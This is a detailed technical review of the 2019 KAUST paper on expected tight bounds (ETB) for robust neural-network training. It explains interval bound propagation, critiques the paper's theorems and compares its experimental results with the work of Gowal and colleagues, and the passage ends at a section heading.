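# Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Neural Network Training (Alsubaihi, Bibi, Alfadly, Hamdi and Ghanem)

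## What problem were the authors trying to solve?

*Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Training* (2019) is a machine-learning paper by Salman Alsubaihi, Adel Bibi, Modar Alfadly, Abdullah Hamdi and Bernard Ghanem of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. Ghanem, the last author, was Bibi's doctoral supervisor. The paper proposes a fast way to estimate how far a neural network's outputs can move when its input changes slightly, and a way to train image classifiers with that estimate. The first version, which appeared in May 2019 without Hamdi as an author, called its bounds "probabilistically true". By August the title had become *Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Deep Neural Network Training* (2019). "Expected" is more accurate, because the theorem behind the estimate concerns an average over random weights and does not guarantee anything about an individual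 network.

Alsubaihi and colleagues wanted to make it easier to train networks that withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to their input. An existing method took little computation, but it relied on very loose estimates of the output range and needed a carefully tuned training procedure. The authors argued that tighter estimates would make training easier, which could make the networks more robust.

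An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one number per class, called a logit. Its answer is the class with the largest logit. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, often too small for a person to notice, chosen to make that answer wrong. Ordinary networks are very vulnerable to such changes. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained a standard network on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and it misclassified 0.65% of the test images. When they let an attack change every pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rose to 27.72%, and with changes of up to 0.2 it rose to 99.57%.

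A perturbation usually counts as small if it changes each pixel by no more than a fixed limit. For an input x and a radius ε, the perturbation box (an ℓ∞ ball) is the set of all inputs whose coordinates each lie within ε of the corresponding coordinate of x. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so its box is a cube in 784 dimensions. The true range of an output is the smallest interval that contains every value the output takes on the box. Knowing the true ranges of the differences between logits would be enough to tell whether any perturbation in the box can change the network's answer.

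### Attacking a network and proving it safe

One way to test a network is to attack it, and the standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a point in the box, computes which small change to the input would most increase the network's error, makes that change, moves the result back into the box if it has left, and repeats. PGD accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after this attack.

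A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, though. Gowal and colleagues give the example of a small network and an image of an eight, with ε = 0.1. The network still classified the image as an eight after 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starting points, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation in the same box that made the network classify it as a two.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a sound method proves that the network classifies the input correctly under every perturbation in the box. The network's real robust accuracy is at least its certified accuracy and at most its PGD accuracy. For one network that Gowal and colleagues trained for robustness, at ε = 0.3 on MNIST, PGD caused errors on 6.12% of the test images, and the proof failed on 8.05%.

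In principle, a computer can settle the question exactly. The networks alternate affine layers, which multiply their input by a matrix and add offsets, with ReLU layers, which replace every negative value with zero. Once we know which hidden units the ReLU sets to zero, what remains is a linear function, and its extremes over a box are easy to find. Many units have a value before the ReLU that keeps the same sign throughout the box. The others are called unstable, and with m unstable units there may be up to 2^m on-off patterns to check. Exact verifiers use mixed-integer or satisfiability solvers, which can rule out many patterns without checking each one, but the search is still exponential in the worst case. The problem is NP-complete, and Alfadly, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Network Moments*, judge such verifiers too computationally demanding for deep networks.

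Exact solvers are fast enough for a final check but far too slow to use during training. Gowal and colleagues ran one on their trained networks with a limit of ten minutes per image, used a looser method when time ran out, and counted the image as a failure if neither method gave a proof. Their MNIST training runs took 60,000 steps of 100 images each, or six million images. Running the solver on all of them would take about 69 days per training run at one second per image, and about 114 years at ten minutes per image.

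### Interval bound propagation

Training therefore needs a method that takes less computation, even if it is not exact. A sound bound is an interval guaranteed to contain the true range for the given network and input, though it may be wider than that range. Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes about the least computation of any way to get one. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, one layer at a time, using only two rules.

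For an affine layer Ax + b, write the limits on the input as a centre c and a half-width r. The output then has

centre Ac + b, half-width |A|r,

where |A| is the matrix A with all its minus signs removed. The absolute values are there because the worst case for any one output is every input moving to whichever end of its interval pushes that output the same way. For the ReLU, which never decreases, it is enough to apply the function to both ends: the interval [l, u] becomes [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)].

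All this takes about as much computation as running the network twice. On the smallest MNIST network that Gowal and colleagues used, a pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training and 3.5 seconds with IBP. Training on PGD attacks took 8.5 seconds, and a competing method with tighter sound bounds took two minutes.

Each rule loses nothing when applied once: the limits on each single output are exact. The trouble starts when one chains them. A made-up network with two hidden units is enough to see it:

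g(x) = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), with x in [−1, 1].

The absolute value of x, for x in [−1, 1], can be written as an affine-ReLU-affine block, which is a linear layer with offsets, then a ReLU that sets negative values to zero, then another linear layer. Its true range is [0, 1]. Under interval bound propagation (IBP), the first layer produces x and −x, each with limits [−1, 1], and the ReLU narrows both to [0, 1]. The last layer adds them, giving [0, 2]. An output of 2 would need x and −x to equal 1 at the same time, but IBP doesn't rule this out because it tracks each unit's limits separately and ignores that both units depend on the same x.

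The error grows with each layer. Suppose a layer has 500 inputs and 500 outputs, with weights drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution of mean zero and variance 1/500, as they might be at the start of training. If every input has half-width r, the affine rule gives each output a half-width of about 17.8r. The ReLU cuts an interval centred near zero roughly in half, which leaves a factor of about nine per layer. Real perturbations don't grow that fast, because such a layer increases the Euclidean length of any vector at most about twofold. This is a rough estimate for random weights, but it is consistent with Gowal and colleagues' warning that the intermediate intervals can explode in larger models.

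### Training with loose intervals

Despite this, Gowal and colleagues got IBP to work, and their recipe is what the KAUST group set out to simplify. From the limits on the outputs they build a set of worst-case logits: the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limit for every other class. If the correct class still has the largest value, the network's answer is proved safe on the whole box. (To get these logits they merge the last linear layer with the comparison between classes, which recovers a little of the lost dependence between units.) The training loss is then a weighted sum,

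L = κ · ℓ(ordinary logits) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(worst-case logits),

where ℓ is cross-entropy, the usual measure of classification error. The weight κ sets how much fitting the data counts against resisting perturbations.

If the intervals are enormous, the second term carries little useful information, and the network never starts to learn. So ε and κ change during training. They start at ε = 0 and κ = 1, which is ordinary training. On MNIST, this warm-up lasts 2,000 steps. Over the next 10,000, ε rises to its target while κ falls to 0.5 or 0, whichever works better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the warm-up takes 5,000 steps and the ramp takes 50,000, half of the run. The target ε for CIFAR-10 is also 10% larger than the radius at which the network is meant to be robust.

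The gradual increase in ε is essential. Without it, no model exceeded 11.35% accuracy in tests on MNIST with ε = 0.4. A network that classified every digit as a one would get the same score, because ones make up 11.35% of the test digits.

With the schedules, the weights adapt during training until the intervals are no longer loose. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, IBP alone fails to certify 8.21% of the test images, only slightly more than the 8.05% that the exact solver cannot certify. This training lowers ordinary accuracy, at least on harder data. On CIFAR-10, the network that Gowal and colleagues trained for ε = 8/255 misclassified 50.51% of unperturbed test images, compared with 16.66% for a standard network.

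Alsubaihi and colleagues attribute the difficulty to loose intervals, which they think make the training "complex and involved". If the intervals were narrow from the start, one could choose ε and the loss weight once and keep them fixed. Their loss has nearly the same form as the one above, but κ now multiplies the worst-case term, and both κ and ε stay constant throughout training. They get narrower intervals by bounding a linear approximation of the block instead of the block itself, so the bounds are no longer guaranteed to hold for the block. They call these expected tight bounds (ETB).

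### The group's earlier formulas

Researchers at KAUST knew the affine-ReLU-affine block well. Bibi told Petersen, in *Student Focus*, a profile from the university's news service, that he was studying the block's probabilistic, geometric and interval-bound properties, among others. He built his dissertation, *Understanding a Block of Layers in Deep Neural Networks*, around it. The most important part of this work for ETB is a pair of formulas in *Analytic Expressions for Probabilistic Moments of PL-DNN with Gaussian Input* (Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem, 2018). They describe what the block's output looks like on average when its input is Gaussian noise, rather than what it looks like for the worst input in a box.

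Write the block as g(x) = B max(Ax + c₁, 0) + c₂, and let x have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Before the ReLU, hidden unit v is then Gaussian too, with mean m = (Aμ + c₁)ᵥ and with a variance s² that one reads off the diagonal of AΣAᵀ. After the ReLU its average is

m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s),

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of a standard Gaussian. When m is far above zero this is nearly m, when m is far below zero it is nearly nothing, and at m = 0 it is about 0.4s. Multiplying these averages by B and adding c₂ gives the exact mean output of the block, with no simulation.

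The variance is harder, because it depends on how the hidden units move together. In 2018 the group could derive it only for noise with mean zero and a first layer without offsets. Under those conditions a unit's average square after the ReLU is s²/2, and for two units with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and covariance s₁₂, the average product after the ReLU is

(1/2π) [ s₁₂ arcsin(s₁₂/(s₁s₂)) + √(s₁²s₂² − s₁₂²) ] + s₁₂/4.

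If x is Gaussian with standard deviation s in the two-unit network above, the units x and −x have covariance −s². The formula then gives exactly zero for the average product, which is correct because the two units are never positive together. IBP drops this dependence. The mean output is about 0.80s and the variance about 0.36s².

Two years later, Alfadly and colleagues extended the variance expression to Gaussian input with any mean and to first layers with offsets, but the new expression is much longer and involves infinite series.

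For deeper networks, Bibi and colleagues picked one ReLU layer and approximated everything before and after it as linear, so the formulas were no longer exact. They compared the formulas with 75,000 random samples per trial on LeNet, a small four-layer network, trained on MNIST. For most logits the sampled mean was within about 10% of the predicted value, but for the digit four it was only 0.58 times that value. The sampled variances were typically about half the predicted ones.

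The group had already tried the mean formula in training before the ETB paper. *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem, 2019) used it as an extra penalty to make networks resist Gaussian noise. Researchers still cite the 2018 paper, for instance in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026).

The 2018 work gives a mean and a variance under noise, whereas the ETB paper needs limits that hold against an adversary. The ETB paper can still use the earlier result because its claim is about an average over random weights. When the input has many coordinates, random weights make the values entering the ReLU approximately Gaussian, so the proof can cite the 2018 work for a quantity it needs, the average square of a unit's value after the ReLU.

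## How are the expected bounds computed, and what is proved about them?

The linear approximation behind ETB replaces each hidden unit's ReLU with a fixed on-off switch. This makes the block a single affine function, whose exact extremes over a box are easy to compute.

Take a block with n inputs, k hidden units and one output,

g(x) = a₂ᵀ max(A₁x + b₁, 0) + b₂,

and a perturbation box of radius ε around x. Alsubaihi and colleagues compute their interval in four steps (𝟏 is a vector of ones):

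1. Compute the upper limit of every hidden unit before the ReLU, u₁ = A₁x + b₁ + ε|A₁|𝟏. This is the IBP rule for an affine layer, and it is exact for each unit.
2. Build a mask M, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit whose upper limit is zero or more and a 0 for every other unit.
3. Put M in the place of the ReLU. The result is the affine function a₂ᵀM(A₁x + b₁) + b₂.
4. Read off its extremes over the box:

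a₂ᵀM(A₁x + b₁) + b₂ ± ε|a₂ᵀMA₁|𝟏.

The half-width is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of the row vector a₂ᵀMA₁. Entry j is the net effect of input j on the output through the units that the mask keeps. If an input raises the output through one unit and lowers it through another, the two effects cancel. IBP takes absolute values at each layer, so it adds the magnitudes of the two effects instead.

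Only the unstable units cause any error. If a unit's upper limit is negative, the ReLU outputs zero everywhere in the box, and deleting the unit changes nothing. If its lower limit is positive, the ReLU has no effect and the unit really is linear. An unstable unit can take negative values, which the ReLU would replace with zero and the mask lets through. Writing yᵢ for the value of unit i before the ReLU, the approximation differs from the true output by

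Σ a₂(i) min(yᵢ, 0), summed over the unstable units.

When there are no unstable units, ETB gives the true range exactly, which IBP often fails to do. When there are many unstable units, those with positive output weights push the approximation too low and those with negative weights push it too high. Much of this error cancels when the signs are randomly mixed.

The approximation error doesn't always cancel, though. In the two-unit network from the previous section, max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), both hidden units have an upper limit of 1, so the mask keeps both, and the approximation is x + (−x) = 0. ETB therefore gives the interval [0, 0], which implies that the output is constant, although its true range is [0, 1].

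### Deeper networks

For a network with L affine layers, the authors repeat the same steps block by block. Leaving out the offsets, they start from G₀ = A₁ and compute, for each hidden layer i from 1 to L − 1,

Mᵢ = the mask for the upper limits Gᵢ₋₁x + ε|Gᵢ₋₁|𝟏,

Gᵢ = Aᵢ₊₁ Mᵢ Gᵢ₋₁.

The output interval is G_{L−1}x ± ε|G_{L−1}|𝟏. Each G maps the original input directly to a later layer, so interval widths don't multiply from layer to layer as they do in IBP. But only the first mask uses exact bounds. Later masks use the approximate network's bounds, which can be too low, so the recursion may delete a unit that some perturbation would switch on.

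The authors describe their bounds as "slightly more expensive" to compute, which seems optimistic for the full recursion. With 500 inputs and 500 units per layer, IBP needs two matrix-vector products per layer, or 500,000 multiplications. The recursion needs a product of two 500-by-500 matrices, or 125 million multiplications, and it needs a new product for every image because the masks depend on the image. Graphics processors compute such products efficiently, so the difference in running time would be smaller than this count suggests.

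In a convolutional network, G would have a row for every hidden unit and a column for every pixel value. The authors found the recursion too computationally demanding, so they take the masks from the IBP upper limits instead. Once all the masks are known, one can multiply from the output end, starting with one row per logit, without building the large matrices. For a single block, the two variants give the same interval.

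IBP masks are safer in one respect, because they delete only units that are off throughout the box. But in a deep network with random weights, IBP limits are so wide that few upper limits are negative. The mask then keeps almost every unit, and ETB treats the network almost as if it had no ReLUs.

### From high probability to an average

The claim about this interval became weaker between versions. The May 2019 version, *Probabilistically True and Tight Bounds for Robust Deep Neural Network Training* (Alsubaihi, Bibi and colleagues, 2019), described the intervals as "true bounds with overwhelming probability" and stated that ETB would contain the true range with high probability once the input dimension was large enough.

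The first part of their theorem concerned the interval given by the block's mean output plus or minus m standard deviations, for a random input in the box. They argued that this interval contains the true range with overwhelming probability if m is large enough. The second part compared ETB with that interval only on average over random weights, so the theorem did not show that ETB itself contains the true range with overwhelming probability.

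Alsubaihi and colleagues revised the paper in July, August and December 2019 and in June 2021. The abstract of the retitled version refers to "true bounds in expectation". In the December text, the statement about m standard deviations became an assumption instead of part of the theorem, but some of the old wording remained, including the description of the bounds as "probabilistically true" in the conclusion.

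### Theorem 1: coverage on average

In the December version, Alsubaihi and colleagues take the entries of A₁ and a₂ to be independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and standard deviations σ_A and σ_a. They then make what they call their key assumption: for some sufficiently large m, the average true range lies within m standard deviations of the block's mean output. The mean and standard deviation are over both the random weights and a uniformly random point in the box. Theorem 1 is the conclusion that, for large n,

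E[lower end of ETB] ≤ E[lower end of the true range],

E[upper end of the true range] ≤ E[upper end of ETB],

where E is the average over the random weights.

The proof compares two widths. Since a₂ has mean zero, both the ETB interval and the interval of m standard deviations have b₂ as their average centre. The half-width of ETB is a sum of n terms, one per input, so it grows like n. For the standard deviation, the authors use a central limit theorem to treat each hidden unit's value before the ReLU as Gaussian, with variance

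σ_A² (nε²/3 + sum of the squares of x's coordinates).

The group's 2018 formula gives the average square after the ReLU, and the standard deviation of the output grows like √n. For large enough n, n exceeds m√n, so ETB is wider than the interval of m standard deviations, which by assumption contains the average true range.

The weak point is that m stays fixed while n grows. A simple calculation, not in the paper, shows that m must grow with n. Take a linear function with n independent Gaussian weights of mean zero and standard deviation σ, on a box centred at zero that extends ε in each direction. The function's maximum over the box is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or about 0.80εσn. Its standard deviation at a random point in the box is about 0.58εσ√n. The maximum is about 1.4√n standard deviations above the mean, which is 39 standard deviations for an MNIST image and 77 for a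 CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 input values.

A random point almost never gets near the maximum, because every coordinate would have to move in the worst direction at once. So m must grow like √n, and m√n then grows like n, as the width of ETB does. Which interval is wider therefore depends on constants that the paper doesn't compare.

The constants can be worked out in at least one case, where the box is centred at zero, the first layer has no offsets, and there are far more inputs than hidden units. The possible values of the k hidden units before the ReLU then nearly fill a ball of radius R, with R about 0.80εσ_A n. Leaving out b₂, the largest output over this ball is R times the Euclidean length of a₂ with its negative entries set to zero. The upper end of ETB is R times the length of a₂ itself, which is at least as large. If the positive and negative entries of a₂ are about balanced,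 ETB contains the true range and is about √2, or 1.4, times as wide.

Theorem 1's conclusion is therefore correct in this case and may well be correct for Gaussian weights more generally, but the argument from growth rates doesn't prove it.

The December proof also has an inequality the wrong way round. It requires a lower bound on the average square root of the number of kept units, but it uses √k, which is an upper bound because there are only k units. This is easy to repair because, with zero-mean weights, the mask keeps nearly every unit when n is large, so the growth rate stays the same.

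Even with a complete proof, the theorem would guarantee nothing about a particular network. Suppose the upper end of ETB were 3 above the true maximum in half of all random networks and 1 below it in the other half. It would be 1 too high on average, which satisfies the theorem, but the interval would miss part of the true range in half the networks. We also couldn't tell from an average over random weights which half a trained network would belong to.

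### Theorem 2: narrower than IBP on average

The second theorem compares the width of ETB with that of IBP. Here only the output weights a₂ are random, again independent Gaussians with mean zero, while A₁ and b₁ are fixed. Write sⱼ for the sum of column j of A₁, pⱼ for the sum of its absolute entries and qⱼ for its Euclidean length. The theorem requires that, for every input j,

xⱼsⱼ/√(2π) + (sum of the entries of b₁)/(2n) ≥ ε(qⱼ − pⱼ/√(2π)).

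If this holds, the IBP interval is at least as wide as the ETB interval on average over a₂.

The reason is the cancellation described earlier. Each input affects the output through up to k hidden units. With random signs, the net effect grows like √k, while the sum of the absolute effects grows like k. For a box centred at zero, Gaussian weights, no offsets and many inputs, IBP is about √(k/2π) times as wide as ETB. The two are about equally wide with six or seven hidden units, and with 500, IBP is about nine times as wide. With only two or three units, ETB is usually wider.

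Alsubaihi and colleagues call the condition in Theorem 2 "very mild". To support this, they take the entries of A₁ to be standard Gaussians and compute the average of the bracket on the right-hand side. (This is Proposition 1 in the May version and Proposition 3 in the December one.) Their result is approximately

√k − k√(2/π),

which is negative from two hidden units onward. The left-hand side is zero on average, so they conclude that the condition is satisfied for large enough k.

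The second term should be k/π, because the average of pⱼ is k√(2/π) and the condition divides pⱼ by √(2π). The corrected expression, √k − k/π, also becomes negative, but only with about 10 or more hidden units. Most practical layers have more than that, so the correction alone makes little difference.

A bigger difficulty is that the condition has to hold for every input, and Alsubaihi et al. checked only averages. With k = 100, ε = 0.1, xⱼ = 1 and no offsets, the right-hand side is about −2.2, while the left-hand side varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 4. The condition then fails for roughly three in ten inputs, so a network with hundreds of inputs would almost certainly violate it for at least one. The proof in the appendix also requires the left-hand side to be non-negative, which has a probability of one half for any given input with random weights.

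This means that Theorem 2 covers far fewer networks than "very mild" suggests. ETB can still be narrower than IBP when the condition fails, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For a box centred at zero, the direct calculation gives IBP about four times the width of ETB at k = 100.

### Are trained weights like random ones?

Both theorems depend on Gaussian weights, and Alsubaihi and colleagues give an example without them in which ETB's bounds are far too wide. They set A₁ to 1,000 times the identity matrix, every entry of b₁ to −999, every entry of a₂ to −10 and b₂ to zero, and let each of the n inputs vary between −1 and 1. Each hidden unit then ranges from −1,999 to 1 before the ReLU and from 0 to 1 after it. IBP gives [−10n, 0], which is also the true range because every hidden unit depends on a different input. The mask keeps all the units because each can reach 1,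 so ETB doesn't clip their large negative values to zero. ETB therefore gives [−10n, 19,990n], which is 2,000 times as wide as the true range.

In this example ETB still contains the true range, so its only fault is that it is very loose. ETB fails more seriously on the two-unit network, where it is too narrow and would lead a user to underestimate what an attacker can do.

The authors argue that real networks come close enough to meeting the Gaussian assumption. Training often includes an ℓ₂ penalty, which discourages large weights and, they say, pushes the weights toward a zero-mean Gaussian distribution. They also trained a medium-sized convolutional network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without the penalty, and plotted histograms of the weights in its first six layers. They judged the histograms to be "not far from the Gaussian assumption".

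But the theorems assume that the weights are independent as well as Gaussian, and a histogram can't show whether they are independent. Shuffling all the weights within each layer of a trained network would leave the histograms unchanged, but the network would almost certainly stop working, because what it has learned is largely in how its weights relate to each other.

The two-unit example extends easily to networks of any size, so ETB can fail completely even when the histogram of weights is perfectly Gaussian. In one such network, half the rows of A₁ are drawn from a Gaussian distribution and the other half are their negatives. Each pair of opposite rows has the same output weight, also drawn from a Gaussian, and there are no offsets. Around x = 0, the mask keeps every unit and each pair cancels, so ETB has zero width. But the actual output is a weighted sum of absolute values, which changes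 across the box.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a neat example, but training on the ETB loss could move a network partway towards it, because the loss depends on the entries of a₂ᵀMA₁, which the optimiser can shrink through cancellation. The intervals would then narrow more than the true ranges do.

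## What did the experiments show?

Alsubaihi and colleagues started with random networks, where the Gaussian assumption holds by construction, then checked one trained network, and then used ETB to train classifiers. They measured coverage with Γ, the fraction of the true range that the ETB interval contains.

### Coverage on random networks

Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Neural Network Training averages Γ over 1,000 random two-layer networks for each combination of n inputs and k hidden units. Each network has Gaussian weights and its own Gaussian input, and ε is 0.1. The paper estimates the true range by running each network on a million random points in the box and on all 2ⁿ corners.

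Coverage rose with the number of inputs, as Theorem 1 predicts, and 15 inputs were enough for full coverage even with 1,000 hidden units. In deeper networks, where every layer had as many units as there were inputs, coverage was better with 20 inputs than with 10 at every depth tested. ETB does badly with very few inputs. The paper plots some five-layer networks with two inputs and describes its own bounds there as "far from being true".

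Sampling can miss the most extreme outputs, so the estimated range can be narrower than the true one but never wider. This makes full coverage look more common than it is. The effect is probably small here, because a two-layer network is close to linear on a small box, and a linear function always has its extremes at the corners.

A short calculation that is not in the paper gives an estimate of how close the tested networks are to linear. With 15 inputs and ε = 0.1, only about a quarter of the hidden units are unstable, and the mask treats the rest exactly. With 3,072 inputs drawn from the same distribution, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, nearly every unit would be unstable. Alsubaihi et al. point out that practical networks have far more than 15 inputs and take this as reassuring, but those networks are also much further from linear. Their extrapolation to more inputs may still be right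 for Gaussian weights, since the calculation for centred boxes in the previous section also gave full coverage with many inputs.

### A million times narrower than IBP

"Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Neural Network Training" compares the widths of ETB and IBP intervals on similar random networks. In two-layer networks, ETB's advantage over IBP grew with the number of hidden units at every ε tested, from 0.01 to 1. The advantage also grew with depth, and in fully connected networks with 500 inputs and 500 units per layer, the ETB interval was more than a million times narrower than the IBP interval at ten layers.

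That figure is less surprising given how fast IBP intervals grow. They widen about ninefold per layer in such networks, by the earlier rough estimate, while ETB intervals hardly grow at all. Over seven layers, that difference compounds to a factor of nearly five million.

A narrow interval is useful only if it contains the true range. Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Neural Network Training tested this on deep networks with up to 20 inputs. It could not test the networks with 500 inputs, which produced the million-fold improvement, because their input regions have 2⁵⁰⁰ corners.

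### A trained network, checked exactly

The December 2019 version adds a test on a real classifier that the May version lacked. Alsubaihi and colleagues trained the smallest of Gowal and colleagues' architectures on MNIST to about 99% accuracy. The network has 784 inputs, too many to enumerate the corners, so they used an exact mixed-integer solver to compute the true ranges on 100 random images.

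| ε | Average Γ | Lowest Γ | IBP width divided by ETB width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 17.4 |
| 0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 15.3 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.635 | 14.6 |

This is the most informative experiment in the paper, because neither the network nor the true range is idealised. At the two smaller radii, ETB contained the whole true range on every image, even though the trained weights are not independent Gaussians and the theorems don't apply. It was also about 15 times narrower than IBP, which is a real improvement but far less than a factor of a million.

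At ε = 0.03, ETB's bounds no longer cover the full true range for every image. "Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Neural Network Training" still describes them as "a super set to the true bounds", which is inconsistent with its own results. On the worst image, ETB missed 36.5% of the true range. Since no image lost more than that, the average coverage of 0.97 over 100 images means that at least seven had incomplete coverage.

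An interval that is too narrow can give a false guarantee. Suppose that the correct class's lead over its nearest rival really ranges from −1.5 to 8.5 within the box (the numbers are made up). A negative lead means that the network gives the wrong answer. An interval with Γ = 0.635 could run from 2.15 to 8.5. Someone relying on it would conclude that the correct class always leads by at least 2.15, even though some perturbation in the box makes the network give the wrong answer.

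The user can identify the images for which ETB gives bad bounds only by running the exact solver, which removes the need for ETB.

The radii are also small. The authors later trained MNIST networks at ε between 0.1 and 0.4, so the failure at 0.03 occurs at less than a third of the smallest training radius. They report no coverage for larger radii or for any network trained with the ETB loss, where it would be most useful because that loss rewards cancellation.

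Γ also measures only coverage, so an extremely wide interval would score 1. For the trained network, the paper compares the width of ETB with IBP but not with the true range. Its figures allow a rough estimate of the absolute widths. The average difference between the IBP and ETB widths was 644 at ε = 0.01 and 2,255 at ε = 0.03. If the ratios in the table are treated as ratios of averages, the ETB intervals were about 39 and 166 wide, respectively. Judging whether these are tight requires the true widths, which the solver must have produced but the paper does not report.

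### Training with the bounds

For the training experiments, Alsubaihi and colleagues took the small, medium and large convolutional architectures from Gowal and colleagues. They trained each on MNIST with ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, 8/255, 16/255 and 0.1. That makes 24 settings for ETB and the same 24 for IBP. The loss for ETB was

L = ℓ(ordinary logits) + κ · ℓ(worst-case logits),

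with the worst-case logits taken from the ETB intervals. Setting κ to zero gives ordinary training, which served as another baseline.

For both methods, they searched over three learning rates (0.1, 0.001 and 0.0001) and two temperatures, which rescale the logits, and kept the best models. They don't say whether "best" means most accurate or most robust, and they give no values for κ when describing the search.

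They then attacked every network with PGD at all four radii for its dataset and averaged the four accuracies. They plotted each network's test accuracy against its average PGD accuracy, leaving out networks with a test accuracy below 97.5% on MNIST or 40% on CIFAR-10, which they considered training failures.

They draw three conclusions from the plots:

- ETB trained every architecture at every ε, while IBP managed the large MNIST network only at ε = 0.1.
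- Networks trained with ETB always had higher PGD accuracy than ordinary ones, with similar or better test accuracy.
- IBP networks were very robust, but their test accuracy was "drastically affected".

The abstract of the May version claimed "the best robustness-accuracy trade-off", which by December had become an "impressive" one.

The paper gives these results only as plots, so readers can compare the positions of points but can't recover exact values. The averages also combine very different tests, so a network that resists small perturbations almost perfectly and large ones not at all can have the same average as one that does moderately well throughout. The appendix has separate plots for each test radius, which help distinguish such cases.

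The accuracy cut-offs matter more on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues reached 49.49% test accuracy with IBP at ε = 8/255. The KAUST group also trained at 16/255 and at 0.1, which is more than three times 8/255, and an IBP network could easily fall below 40% at these larger values. A cut-off would then exclude the networks that lost the most accuracy in exchange for robustness, so a plot of that trade-off would be missing one end.

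Another, less flattering explanation for why ETB training never failed is that narrow intervals produce a small penalty, which disturbs ordinary learning very little. If the intervals are narrow because they miss part of the true range, the network also gets less pressure to become robust. The higher PGD accuracy compared with ordinary training shows that the penalty has some effect, but ordinary training is a weak baseline.

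### What the comparison leaves out

The results in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), the conference version of the IBP paper, show how low that bar is. Its MNIST error rates are enough to estimate where its networks would fall on the KAUST group's plot. The table doesn't give the two robust networks' errors at ε = 0.1, but each should lie between that network's errors at zero and at 0.2, which gives a narrow range for the average.

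| Training method | Test accuracy | PGD accuracy, averaged over ε = 0.1 to 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 99.35% | 18.4% |
| IBP, trained at ε = 0.4 | 98.34% | 93.9–94.5% |
| PGD attacks, trained at ε = 0.4 | 99.30% | 96.5–96.9% |

The last row shows the comparison most clearly missing from the ETB paper, adversarial training, which trains a network on PGD attacks. Like ETB, it gives no guarantee, and it is the obvious competitor if PGD accuracy is the measure. On MNIST it beat IBP on both unperturbed and attacked images. Results on CIFAR-10 were mixed. At ε = 8/255, adversarial training misclassified fewer unperturbed images than IBP (20.33% against 50.51%) but more attacked ones (75.95% against 65.23%). Alsubaihi and colleagues cite adversarial training as a defence and use PGD attacks in their evaluation, but they don't include an adversarially trained network.

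ETB could still be worthwhile if it took less computation than adversarial training, which needs several attack steps for each batch, but the paper gives no training times.

Certified accuracy is missing too. IBP training sacrifices some accuracy to produce networks that a sound method can prove safe, and a plot of PGD accuracy doesn't measure that benefit. The authors could have computed certified accuracy for at least the small ETB networks, since they had already run an exact solver on that architecture. The December version also doesn't state how many steps or restarts the attack used, so the attack's strength is hard to judge. Gowal and colleagues used 200 steps and 10 restarts.

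### Was the IBP baseline fair?

The two groups' results for IBP are hard to reconcile. Alsubaihi and colleagues report that IBP trained the large MNIST network successfully (to a test accuracy of at least 97.5%) only at ε = 0.1. In the table from Gowal and colleagues, the IBP network trained at ε = 0.4 has a test accuracy of 98.34%, which is well above that threshold and not a drastic loss of accuracy.

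That table doesn't list the architecture behind each row, so it alone doesn't prove that the large network was the one that succeeded. But Gowal and colleagues also trained ten large MNIST networks independently and plotted their accuracy during training, with and without PGD attacks at ε = 0.3. They describe the training as stable and the results as consistent.

The gradual increase in ε may explain the discrepancy. Gowal and colleagues consider it necessary mainly because intervals explode in larger models. Without it, one would expect a large network to train at 0.1 but not at 0.2 or above.

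The ETB paper doesn't make clear whether the baseline used schedules for κ and ε. Alsubaihi et al. write that their own procedure avoids varying κ and ε "in contrast to IBP", which suggests that they associated the schedules with IBP training. But when they describe their baseline, they mention only the shared search over learning rates and temperatures, which they included for "stronger baselines and fair comparison".

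Alsubaihi and colleagues released code with the May version, but it also doesn't settle whether they used schedules for the IBP baseline. Its basic training command takes one value of ε and one trade-off coefficient, and its documentation lists no option for changing either during a run. This fits their description of ETB training. If they used the same command for IBP, the baseline had no schedules, but they may have used a separate script.

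The released command has settings for stochastic gradient descent with momentum, while Gowal and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and lowered the learning rate twice during training. The length of training also affects the results. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, IBP left 71.70% of test images uncertified after 350 passes through the data and 67.96% after 3,200. The December ETB paper doesn't state the length of its runs.

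The architecture also differs slightly. The last hidden layer of the large network has 200 units in the ETB paper and 512 in the original. This cuts the number of weights on CIFAR-10 from about 17 million to about 7 million, because most of them feed into that layer.

The KAUST group wanted to show that tighter intervals make a simple training procedure work. Training both methods without schedules would still be a reasonable test of that narrower claim, and ETB would have passed it, since all its networks trained. But such a comparison couldn't show that ETB gives a better trade-off than IBP as its developers used it, and their published MNIST results suggest that a properly scheduled baseline would have been much harder to beat.

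## How do the bounds compare with worst-case verification, and how was the work received?

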